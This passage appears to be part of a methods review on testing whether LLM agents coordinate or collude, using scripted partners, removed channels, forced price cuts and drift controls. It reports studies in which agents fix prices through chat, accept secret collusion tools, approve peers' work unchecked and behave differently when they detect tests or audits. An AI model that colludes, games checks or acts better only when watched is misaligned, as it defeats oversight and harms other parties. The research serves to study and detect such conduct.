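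In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl used these ideas to study groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are.

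The prompt tells the ten agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range, a method called binary search. If they all do this identically, they usually get stuck. With a hidden number of 105, they would all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 10 and 11, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 90, 100 and 110. To reach 105, some agents have to guess 10 while others guess 11.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The "plain" prompt gave only the rules and the search method. The "persona" prompt added an invented personality for each agent. The "theory of mind" prompt included a personality and told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

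The analysis subtracted a tenth of the hidden number from each guess, sorted the results into high and low, and calculated three measures. The *practical criterion* is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is mutual information, Vₜ is the group's total error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's adjusted guess. It is positive when the group's error predicts the next error better than the members' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. It can miss synergy, because information that several agents share gets subtracted several times. *Emergence capacity* is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about their next pair of guesses, and the group's score is the median over all pairs. The *coalition test* measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether they do so better than the best two of them.

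Riedl compared these measures on the original data and on two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps the total the same but breaks up any lasting roles. The other reorders blocks of two rounds while keeping each round's guesses together, which disrupts patterns over time. This block shuffle leaves about half of the steps from one round to the next intact, so it preserves some of the structure being tested.

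The block shuffle has the same weakness as the simple shuffle in the pricing example. Every agent receives the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, and reordering the rounds breaks the link between that feedback and the agents' actions. Agents that followed the feedback and ignored one another could therefore exceed the null.

The results differed by measure. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. This can happen if many groups scored slightly above their nulls, but then an investigator can't use the test to identify which groups are coordinating. On emergence capacity, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups were significant. In the coalition test, sets of three agents predicted the group's next error only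 with the theory-of-mind prompt, and they predicted it little better than the best pair did. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between prompts.

As a stricter check, Riedl wrote a scripted agent that does a plain binary search and used its behaviour, in place of a time trend, as the baseline. When the guesses were grouped into three bins instead of two, changing the baseline reversed the result for emergence capacity with every prompt. The p-value below is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no synergy.

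| Prompt | p-value, time trend removed | p-value, scripted baseline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl puts more trust in the scripted baseline and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That is reasonable, but the 0.025 comes from the same sparse data and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three prompts. The theory-of-mind prompt also told agents to complement the group, so any coordination there was not entirely spontaneous. With the guesses in two bins, however, the practical criterion stayed positive across all groups after the same scripted correction. The evidence for coordination is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence that a scripted baseline can overturn a result from a shuffled null.

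### Running the test on agents that cannot coordinate

A researcher can also run the entire analysis on groups of scripts that ignore one another. The share of these groups that it flags is the test's actual false-alarm rate. If a test that should flag 5% of them flags 40%, it is counting shared feedback as coordination. If it flags 0.5%, it may be so insensitive that a negative result with LLM agents is only weak evidence that they aren't coordinating. A later section covers how to set the threshold for flagging a group.

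The scripts have to respond to the same cues as the LLM agents, or the test will look better than it is. They also need some randomness, because ten identical binary searchers always make the same guess and so never differ in ways that a measure of synergy could detect.

A more demanding script would toss a coin whenever it was stuck between two numbers. With a hidden number of 105, ten such scripts would reach the right total whenever five chose 10 and five chose 11. The chance of this is about 25% in each round and 94% within ten rounds. Random choices can therefore solve the game without any division of roles. In Riedl's preliminary runs, raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's output more random, increased the odds of success by about 50%, as this explanation would predict.

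Scripted agents still lack the habits that copies of an LLM share. A researcher can include those habits by running LLM agents in separate worlds with the same sequence of news, then analysing "groups" made up of agents that never met. If these artificial groups score as high as real ones, interaction is not needed to explain the score. This method works when outside events supply the cues, but not in the guessing game, where the feedback depends on the group's own guesses.

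Training data is another common cause. In the experiments on conventions described earlier, LLM populations settled on a shared word by playing a "naming game", in which randomly paired agents earn a reward for choosing the same word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results would look the same if the models were drawing on what they had learned about such games in training. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answer that the agents could converge only by adapting to the conventions they encountered.

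The experimenters have the better case on adaptation, because a large enough minority of scripted agents could switch the whole population to a different word. Memory of the game alone would not make the outcome depend on the other players. But the models may well have learned from their training data to repeat a successful word, and the reply accepts that this is possible. Convergence doesn't require a language model either, since agents in the classic naming game settle on a shared convention by simply discarding every word except the last one that matched.

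### Removing the channel and keeping the agents

A researcher can also keep the agents and remove the means by which they influence one another. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clean example in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a single shared store for notes. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

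Two of the agents each needed a number that the other had to work out. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and its partner had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Each then had to multiply its own sum by its partner's, so the correct answer for both was 1,326. Two researchers from the same group each built a version of the software without sharing code. Each version ran 50 worlds with GPT-6 Astra, and both agents answered correctly in 49 worlds of one version and 47 of the other.

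The researchers then made each agent's store private and left the prompts and commands the same. Joint success fell to zero in both versions. The agents still saved their results in every world and used the store more often than before, so they had not stopped trying. The drop is partly due to the task's design, since neither agent could work out the answer alone, but the fall to zero confirms that neither was getting its partner's number by another route.

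Abrahamsson and colleagues also removed the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". The agents still shared a store, but the number of worlds in which one read another's entry fell from 50 to 1, because the agents looked at the store only once, while it was empty. An instruction that seems unrelated to coordination can determine whether agents coordinate.

With the shared store, Claude Sonnet 5 agents succeeded in 0 of 50 and 1 of 50 worlds. When the researchers put the partner's number in the store beforehand, the agents succeeded in 48 of 50 and 50 of 50. They could use a partner's result but rarely saved their own for a partner to find.

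In one version of the study, GPT-5 nano agents appeared to read each other's notes in 17 of 50 worlds. In 15 of those, the only such reads came from agents reopening their own notes, which other agents had overwritten by using the same name. Many of the notes had generic names such as "calc" and "temp". Scripts that save every result as "temp" and then reread it would trigger the same false alarm, so they would make a good negative control for this measure.

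### Plans that do not show in actions

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, added a communication channel instead of removing one. Their agents worked together on tasks such as dividing up software work, and normally all talked on a public channel. In the test condition, two randomly chosen agents also got a private channel. The task prompt stayed the same and did not suggest collusion.

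The researchers measured both words and actions. Another LLM rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, they calculated each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The pair's *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero, so the researchers could not detect a real change. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce.

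Nakamura and colleagues call talk of collusion without matching actions "collusion on paper". Even that label may be too strong for the unprompted agents. In one example they give, an agent messages its partner to say which task it is taking and to suggest they avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

GPT-4.1 mini was a possible exception. Its advantage rose by 2.18 in 50 paired runs, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers extended its test because its first ten runs had shown a large effect, so the estimate is probably too high.

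They also acknowledge that the private channel adds both secrecy and extra room to talk. Giving the control group a second *public* channel would help separate the effects of the two.

### Offering agents a secret tool

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, found much larger effects on actions. They offered agents a secret channel or a secret strategic hint. Either tool became active only if a chosen partner also agreed. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of offers that openly described the tool as unfair to the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these offers but accepted the channel every time it was described neutrally.

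Four smaller models then played games with and without the tools. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and state what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. With the secret channel, alliance members' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Rewards were less equal with the channel, at 0.595 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards, compared with 0.741 in the games without tools.

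In Cleanup, players gather apples that keep growing only if someone cleans a polluted river, and they can briefly freeze their rivals. With the channel, the allies' average score did not rise significantly, but the other players' score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. Measuring only the allies' scores would have missed most of the harm.

The games without tools ran for just as long, so the researchers could check that scores were not drifting apart without them. But besides letting agents communicate, the offer invited them to form a secret alliance, and the Liar's Bar hint included an instruction for partners not to challenge each other. The hint is therefore best seen as a positive control, with the collusion planted in advance. The results are good evidence of how these agents respond to an invitation to collude, but weaker evidence of what they would do with an ordinary private channel.

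### When the messages carry the evidence

In the auction experiment described earlier, nearly all the evidence of collusion comes from the chat logs. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* explains that the price of each trade was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. Sellers could therefore raise the price by asking for more, as long as a buyer's bid still matched.

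When sellers could not message one another, a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. It confirmed the arrangement six times. A DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the other sellers. An ask of 14 would look like fierce competition to someone who saw only the price data.

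Agents may not do what they propose, and most of the published examples are ones that the LLM judge rated 9 or 10 out of 10. A researcher could test whether the deals affected prices by comparing each seller's asking prices with the proposals made in its own game and with proposals from another game with the same costs. If the prices matched both sets of proposals equally well, the messages probably had little influence. Running the auction without messaging would show how much the chat raised prices.

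### Choosing between a missing channel and a script

If agents can do their task without a communication channel, such as a chat function or shared notes, removing that channel is usually a better control than replacing agents with scripts. It keeps the model, its instructions and its tendencies the same, so a difference in outcome suggests that the channel caused it.

Removing the channel between agents works less well when they also need it for the task. Sellers influence one another through prices, but they also need to know those prices to compete. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price, the markup roughly halved, which could reflect less coordination, less information or both. An alternative is to keep the price table but fill it with prices recorded in another run, so that the seller gets the same kind of information, but from rivals that cannot react to what it does.

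Scripts are also safer when agents might find another way to communicate, as the auction sellers did. A script that reads its prices from a prewritten list cannot make a deal with a buyer, even if the researcher has left a channel open by mistake.

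## Checking for strategic behaviour by replacing an agent's partners with scripts

A seller may keep its price high because it expects rivals to retaliate against a cut, or only because it tends to choose high prices. Replacing the rivals with scripts that cannot respond helps distinguish these explanations. If the seller knows it cannot influence the scripts and still behaves as before, its behaviour does not depend on influencing its rivals.

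In the two-seller market from the earlier worked example, suppose a script always charges the monopoly price of 1.92. An LLM seller that matches it earns 0.337 per round, while one that charges 1.66 earns 0.410. Undercutting a live rival might start a price war, so matching could pay better there in the long run. A strategic seller would therefore charge about 1.92 against a live rival and about 1.66 against the script. A seller that charges 1.92 in both cases gives up 0.073 per round against the script with no later benefit, since the script's price never changes.

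This reasoning fails if the seller thinks the script might retaliate, because the seller then has a strategic reason to stay at 1.92. Swapping in a script can change how the partner reacts, what the agent believes about the partner, or both. Economists have argued for more than twenty years about how to interpret such swaps in experiments with people.

### One person and three computers

In a public goods game, people often give money to a common pot even though each would earn more by keeping it. They may be kind, they may hope that others will give in return, or they may not understand the game. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) used computer players to measure how much of the giving came from misunderstanding.

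Their participants played in groups of four for ten rounds, with 50 tokens each per round. A player earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token put in the pot paid half a cent to each of the four players. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and earned the other three players 1.5 cents in total, so a player who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing.

Twenty students played in all-human groups, and 32 others each played with three computers. In each round, the computers together gave three quarters of what the average human group had given in that round. The human groups averaged 124 tokens in round one, for example, so the computers gave 93. The screen showed the computers' total before the player chose, and it included a reminder that players' own choices could not affect the computers' contributions.

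Participants gave 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. Giving to a group of computers could not encourage anyone to give back, and no other player received the money, so Houser and Kurzban attributed all of that giving to confusion. By this measure, confusion accounted for 54% of the giving in the human groups.

The remaining 46% does not measure strategy alone, because replacing people with computers removed kindness as a motive as well as any hope of a return. A researcher could separate the two by giving a script's earnings to a real person. In one experiment that March reviews, people gave more when other participants received the computer players' earnings.

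Giving fell from 46% to 14% of tokens over the ten rounds with computers, but only from 62% to 51% with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole decline in the human groups. But subtracting the computer figures from the human ones implies that socially motivated giving rose from 16% to 37% of tokens. It seems more likely that confusion faded at different speeds in the two conditions.

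Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) make a related objection in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*. Nobody can test whether confused people learn in the same way from computers as from people, so they treat Houser and Kurzban's result as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they had participants choose numbers from 0 to 20 without telling them that the numbers were contributions or that there were other players. Choices fell by 0.18 per round, compared with 0.44 in the ordinary game, so this kind of learning explained 41% of the decline.

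### Matching each player with a twin

Showing the computers' contributions in advance also changed the game, because players in the human groups had to choose without knowing what the others would give. *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes a design that avoids this. Each person in an all-human group has a "twin" who plays with virtual players. The virtual players repeat the recorded choices of the first person's partners, so both twins see the same contributions in every round. The twin also gets a sealed envelope containing those choices and can open it at the end to confirm that nobody altered them.

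Ferraro and Vossler used this design in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2010). The 80 people who played with other people gave 32.5% of their tokens, while their 80 twins gave 16.8%. Confusion therefore accounted for 52% of the giving, close to the earlier estimate. Practice did not eliminate the confusion, and the twins were still giving 10% in round 25. Ferraro and Vossler report that confused players used other players' behaviour as a cue. The twins gave less when the recorded contributions fell.

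An LLM seller that lowers its price after a rival does may be retaliating, or it may be using the rival's price as a guide to what to charge. If it also follows a price list written in advance, and has been told the list is fixed, retaliation is not a good explanation.

Cotten and colleagues found that confusion can even look like altruism. They varied how much each token earned for the giver and for the other players. When both returns doubled, people playing with people gave 4.7 more tokens out of 25, and people playing with virtual players gave 5.0 more. Using a standard statistical model, they estimated that participants would give up 5 to 15 cents to earn another person an extra dollar. The estimate for a virtual player, which received no money, was 4 to 16 cents.

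Confusion can also distort comparisons between groups. In another experiment that Cotten and colleagues analysed, women gave $0.92 more than men when playing with people and $1.24 more when playing with virtual players, so the first difference may not reflect greater generosity. Similarly, if one LLM cooperates more than another with live partners, a researcher should test both with scripts before concluding that their motives differ.

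### What giving to a computer means

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), participants fell into the same types whether they played with people or computers. Some matched what others gave and some gave nothing. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, disagree that confusion is the main reason why people cooperate. They trained participants more thoroughly and found that people gave more to people than to computers, and that the mix of player types also differed. They suggest that people who still gave to computers were mainly following social norms. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* also casts doubt on confusion as an explanation, because telling people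 which strategies maximised individual and group income had no significant effect on how much they gave.

Two replies criticise Wang and colleagues' conclusion. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) points out that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary training, and that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) notes that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments wrongly answered a question about whether the most profitable contribution depended on what others gave. Some may have believed that their choice could influence the others within the same round, so they would have been acting strategically, but in a different game from the one the researchers had designed.

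The critics are right that the training did not remove confusion, but Wang and colleagues have a point that giving to a computer is not necessarily a mistake. An LLM that cooperates with a partner it knows is a script may likewise have misunderstood the payoffs, or it may cooperate out of general habit. Replacing the partner with a script shows only that the LLM is not cooperating to influence its partner.

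Knowing that their partner is a computer also changes how people behave. Across the 90 studies that March reviewed, people were generally more selfish and more rational with computers, and they often learned to exploit them. They may also copy a computer's strategy if they think it is the correct way to play. This makes a change in behaviour after a swap weaker evidence of strategy, because the swap changes more than the partner's ability to respond.

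### One trader and five computers

*It is Not Just Confusion! Strategic Uncertainty in An Experimental Asset Market* (Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, 2017) used computer partners to study price bubbles in experimental asset markets. Traders in these markets know how much an asset will pay on average, so they can work out what it is worth. Yet they often trade it at much higher prices. They may have miscalculated the value, or they may expect other traders to overpay.

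The researchers compared markets of six people with markets of one person and five computer traders. According to an earlier version of the study, *Effect of uncertainty about others' rationality in experimental asset markets* (2012), the computers maximised profit on the assumption that everyone else did too. Participants knew this and knew which kind of market they were in. Someone who predicted the wrong price in a market with computers was probably confused. Any additional error in the all-human market came from uncertainty about the other people.

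The two causes contributed equally to the median error in the first price forecasts. But uncertainty about others had a larger effect on people with perfect scores on a short reasoning test. Akiyama and colleagues report no significant effect on people with low scores. Only people who understood the asset's value had much reason to change their forecast based on who else was trading.

The same may be true of LLMs. A weak model may behave identically with scripts and live partners because it fails to recognise that the difference matters, so the test is worth repeating when a stronger model replaces the weak one.

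### Language models against rule-following bots

An LLM can also learn a script's habits and exploit them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rock-paper-scissors. Four LLMs each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots, or 90,000 choices per model. The researchers compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie earned 0 and a loss cost 1.

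Each of the simpler bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's previous move. Random play wins a third of rounds against any bot and earns 0.67 points per round on average. A player who knew the bot's rule would win about 90% of rounds and earn around 2.65 points per round.

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often against these bots than people did, but less often than a player with perfect knowledge would have. They also approached their best win rate sooner than people did. Neither the models nor the typical human player did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on, perhaps because it could not make good use of a long history.

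Wang and colleagues also searched for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 was even more detailed. These programs are only hypotheses about how the models play, but they may explain why the models found the bots' patterns faster.

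The human players knew that each bot's strategy was fixed, and the LLMs' prompts were based on the same instructions. The experiment therefore shows that LLMs can exploit a script, but not that they can recognise one without being told. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at finding such patterns.

In a pricing experiment, an LLM's behaviour may change over the course of a game against a script, even if it had no strategy at the start. The first few rounds show how it treats an unfamiliar partner, while later rounds may mainly show what it has learned about the script.

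### Forcing a price cut

Scripts can also test whether a seller retaliates. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning sellers kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. A *forced deviation test* checks for this pattern. The researcher waits until prices have settled, has a script take over one seller and cut its price for one round, and then records what the other seller does.

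Suppose the first seller in the two-seller market charges 1.92. A script takes over that seller, cuts its price to 1.66 for one round and then returns it to 1.92. The table shows what four simple kinds of rival would charge before and after the cut.

| Rival | Price before the cut | One round after | Two rounds after | Three rounds after | Four rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
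| Copies the other seller's last price | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Charges the most profitable reply to the last price | 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Punishes a cut for three rounds | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.92 |

The short-sighted best responder and the punisher both reply to a price cut by cutting their own prices, so that reply alone does not show punishment. Only the punisher gives up profit to keep its price low. Two rounds after the cut, when the first seller is back at 1.92, the punisher charges 1.47 and earns 0.366, although it could earn 0.410 by charging 1.66. The return to 1.92 also matters, since a short-sighted seller would have no reason to go back to such a high price.

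A seller that copies the other's price can deter price cuts without planning to. The first seller gains 0.073 in the round when it cuts its price, then loses 0.135 in the next because the copier undercuts it. A forced deviation can therefore show that the sellers' reactions make undercutting unprofitable, but not that either seller intends this. To test for intent, the researcher can tell the LLM that the other seller is a script and will return to 1.92 whatever happens. If the LLM still punishes the cut, it is probably following a habit.

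Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in ordinary play instead. With the prompt that produced higher prices, sellers responded more strongly to their rivals' price changes, and the effects lasted longer. This is consistent with punishment, but the researchers didn't control when price cuts happened, so something else in the earlier rounds could have influenced both sellers. A forced cut removes this problem because the researcher chooses its timing.

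An LLM's next price is partly random, so the researcher should continue the game several times from the same saved round, both with and without the cut. Leaving the script in control afterwards is also safer. If the original LLM takes over again, its history will contain a price cut it did not choose, and its reaction to the cut will be hard to separate from its rival's response.

Each seller needs its own test. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that when a larger and a smaller model shared a market, the larger one could hold the price up while the smaller one followed. A test that forces only one of them to cut its price could therefore miss the seller whose reactions keep prices high.

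### Replacing one of two colluding agents

Cahyono asked what happens to the remaining agent when one of two colluders leaves. Two LLMs checked each other's work on short computer programs. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200, so the correct response was always to reject. But agents earned 10 points when their verdict matched the actual quality of the work, so accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted.

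After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it in several ways. In one version, the rewards stopped and a fresh copy of the same model replaced one agent and kept its name. The table shows how often each agent then accepted work without seeing the log, based on 15 saved histories per model.

| Model | Remaining agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 73% | 0% |
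| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56% | 0% |

The new agent was an LLM, but it rejected every time, so the swap came close to using a script that always rejects. If the remaining agent had been accepting work only in exchange for the same favour, it should have stopped. It mostly kept accepting, so its behaviour was at least partly a habit. The partner still had some influence, because acceptance rates had been higher with the original partners, at 88% for the GPT-6-Luna agents and 100% for the Gemini agents.

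The remaining agents did not accept work blindly. In another version, Cahyono let agents send complete logs and planted faulty work. Colluding agents accepted it in none of 45 cases for two of the models and in 2 of 45 for the third. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough when they could not get the full log. Cahyono contrasts this with Q-learning sellers, whose collusion is fragile against a new rival because each seller has adapted to the one it trained with.

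When the rewards continued, collusion often returned. It returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent and in 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Collusion always returned in DeepSeek pairs, even when both agents were new. An experienced agent can therefore speed up the return of collusion, though the new agents had their own incentive to accept.

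These results come from one unusual task with a rule that nobody could satisfy, and only from pairs that had already colluded. Cahyono also tried two market games but could not use them, because new agents did not start with competitive prices, so persistent collusion would have been indistinguishable from the model's default pricing.

### When the agent recognises the script

An LLM may behave differently with a scripted partner for reasons that have little to do with how it treats live partners. It may recognise the partner as a program, exploit the partner's habits, or conclude that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. If scripts make the test obvious and live partners do not, good behaviour with scripts will look like evidence that the LLM misbehaves only when it can influence somebody.

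Some of Cahyono's other results show that agents can behave very differently when they know someone is checking. When GPT-6-Luna pairs lost 10 points for each unverified acceptance without being told why, they still colluded in 66% of episodes. When a message also named the violation, the rate fell to 19%. With the same message, DeepSeek still colluded in 82% of episodes and Gemini in 86%. The agents were learning about an audit rather than a hidden test, but the results suggest that models respond very differently to scrutiny.

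Searching an agent's reasoning for words such as "test" or "bot" can show that it suspected a test or a scripted partner. Finding no such words does not rule this out, because written reasoning does not always match behaviour, as Wang and colleagues note. A researcher can also copy a finished run and ask the LLM in the copy whether its partner was a script, which leaves the original run unaffected. If the LLM does no better than guessing, it is less likely that the results are explained by the agent recognising the script.

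There are four main ways to present a script, and each has a cost.

**Disclosing the script** to the agent is the clearest test of whether its behaviour depends on expecting a response, but the disclosure may act as an instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a prompt against collusion pushed prices to about 1.03 to 1.05, close to cost and below the competitive price. A notice should therefore state only what the partner is and whether it can react, and agents with live partners should get an equally plain description. Some notices have little effect. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that a new partner with no memory had replaced the old one, they accepted work 73% of the time, the same rate as without the notice.

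**Concealing the script** keeps the prompt identical, so only the partner's behaviour changes, but the agent may still expect a response. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* discusses an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a program. Some of the programs were "extortionate": people earned most by always cooperating but ended up with much less than the program. The most profitable choice was therefore different from the fair one. Experimental economists often avoid concealing programs in this way, however, and March excluded studies that deceived participants.

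A truthful alternative is to tell every agent that its partner has a 50% chance of being a script, and then assign partners with that probability. All agents then get the same prompt, but this can change their behaviour too. In one experiment that March describes, people cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they had a greater chance of meeting a program that played tit for tat.

**Adding noise** makes a script harder to recognise, but a little noise does not help much. Suppose an LLM playing rock-paper-scissors is deciding whether its partner is following a particular rule or choosing at random. If the partner follows the rule 90% of the time, ten rounds will typically multiply the odds in favour of the rule by about 1,000. If it follows the rule only half the time, this takes about 117 rounds, but a script that random may no longer be a useful test of the rule. An LLM that has to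 consider many possible rules will need more rounds in either case.

**Replaying recorded behaviour** makes the partner look realistic, because an LLM made the recorded choices. This is the LLM version of the twin design, and it works best when each game lasts one round. In longer games, the recording stops making sense once the tested agent does something that the original agent did not. For example, the recorded seller might cut its price in response to a cut that the tested agent never made, or answer a question that the tested agent never asked. If the tested agent is a copy of the original, it may make nearly the same choices, so the recorded replies will fit them and the partner can seem to react when it does not.

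If resources allow, the most informative design varies the partner independently of what the agent is told about it. Some agents face live partners and others face replayed ones. Within each group, half are told which kind of partner they have, and half get the same neutral prompt. Comparing live and replayed partners under the neutral prompt shows the effect of real reactions, while comparing the two prompts with replayed partners shows the effect of knowing that the partner cannot react.

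### Comparing scripted and live partners

The table applies only if the scripts charge about the same prices as the live partners. Otherwise, the agent may just be responding to a different price.

| With live partners | With scripted partners | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| High price | High price, although the agent knows the script cannot react | A habit, a norm or a misunderstanding. The agent is not trying to influence its partner. |
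| High price | High price, and the agent does not know that the partner is a script | Little either way. The agent may still expect retaliation. |
| High price | Changes to the most profitable reply as soon as it learns that the script cannot react | The high price depends on expecting a response, which is evidence of strategy. |
| High price | Changes to the most profitable reply only after many rounds | The agent has learned the script's habits. It may or may not have had a strategy at the start. |
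| Competitive price | High price | The script may be holding the price up, or the agent may have found a way to exploit it. |
| Punishes a forced cut, then returns to the high price | Ignores the same cut from a known script | The punishment is probably an attempt to influence the rival. |
| Punishes a forced cut, then returns to the high price | Punishes a known script in the same way | The agent may be copying price cuts out of habit. Its reactions can still keep prices high. |
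| Breaks a rule | Follows the rule, but only when it seems to recognise a test | Test awareness may explain the difference, so it is not good evidence of strategy. |

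## Checking for drift over long runs

An LLM agent may break more rules on day 15 than on day 1 even if the agent has not changed. Four things can change during a long run: the environment, the other agents, the agent's memory and context, and the underlying model. Only the last two can cause drift, because drift means the agent responds differently to the same situation.

### What scripts can and cannot detect

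A scripted agent's rules never change, so it is a fixed reference for detecting changes in the environment. If scripted sellers in a control world start earning less, the cause must be the market, the software or luck. But a control world contains no LLM agents, so it provides no information about the other three sources of change.

To test whether the other agents have changed, a researcher can save the run and replace an agent's partners with fresh copies that have the same model and instructions but no history. If the agent then returns to its earlier behaviour, its partners' histories probably contributed to the change in its behaviour.

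Memories that have nothing to do with a task can still affect how an agent performs it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks with either no memories of the user, mundane memories, or memories of a personal trait such as impatience. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose how thoroughly to validate a large product catalogue. Memories of irrelevant traits worsened 38–83% of the critical settings, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% for mundane memories. The researchers selected scenarios that produced large effects, so typical rates are probably lower. The mundane memories are a good control because they show how much change comes from having any memories at all.

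Many agents also summarise their context when it grows too long. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that these summaries can leave out standing rules that the agent reliably obeyed while they were in its context. An agent that starts breaking a rule on day 10 may be doing so because the rule is no longer in its context.

Clearing the memory and restoring the original instructions removes both causes. But as *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out, the model then receives exactly the same input as a new agent, so it is bound to behave like one. A reset can show that the accumulated text caused a change, but not which part. To find a single harmful memory, *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's state from just before an action and continues from there twice, once with the original memories and once after neutralising one of them. Both continuations start with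 the same tools, environment and random seed, and each pair is run repeatedly. Testing five memories this way takes five extra continuations for every action.

Using a frozen version of the model would rule out the fourth source of change, but researchers who access a model over the internet often can't confirm that it is frozen. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify which version it was serving. Providers can also change a model's behaviour without altering its weights, for example by editing a hidden prompt or sending requests to a different model.

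Such changes are common enough to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months. They detected 2.2 changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at the provider Chutes. At those rates, the chance of a change during a 15-day experiment is about 9% at Fireworks and 3% at Chutes.

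### Subtracting the scripts' change

Suppose the share of LLM agents' actions that fail or break a rule rises from 4% to 11% over a long run. In control worlds, the scripted agents' share rises from 2% to 6%. (These numbers are invented.) A *difference-in-differences* calculation subtracts one change from the other:

(11 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 7 − 4 = 3 percentage points

The 4 points estimate the effect of the environment. The remaining 3 could come from the other agents, memory, a model update or chance. The scripts need their own worlds because LLM agents in the same world could affect the scripts' behaviour. The subtraction would then remove part of the change under study.

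The two types of agent don't have to start at the same rate, but the calculation assumes that the environment adds the same number of percentage points to both. In this example, the conclusion reverses if the environment instead multiplies both rates by the same factor. The scripts' rate tripled, so the LLM agents' rate should have tripled too, to 12%. The actual rate of 11% was slightly lower. Researchers should therefore choose between the two assumptions before they see the results.

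### When the two types react differently

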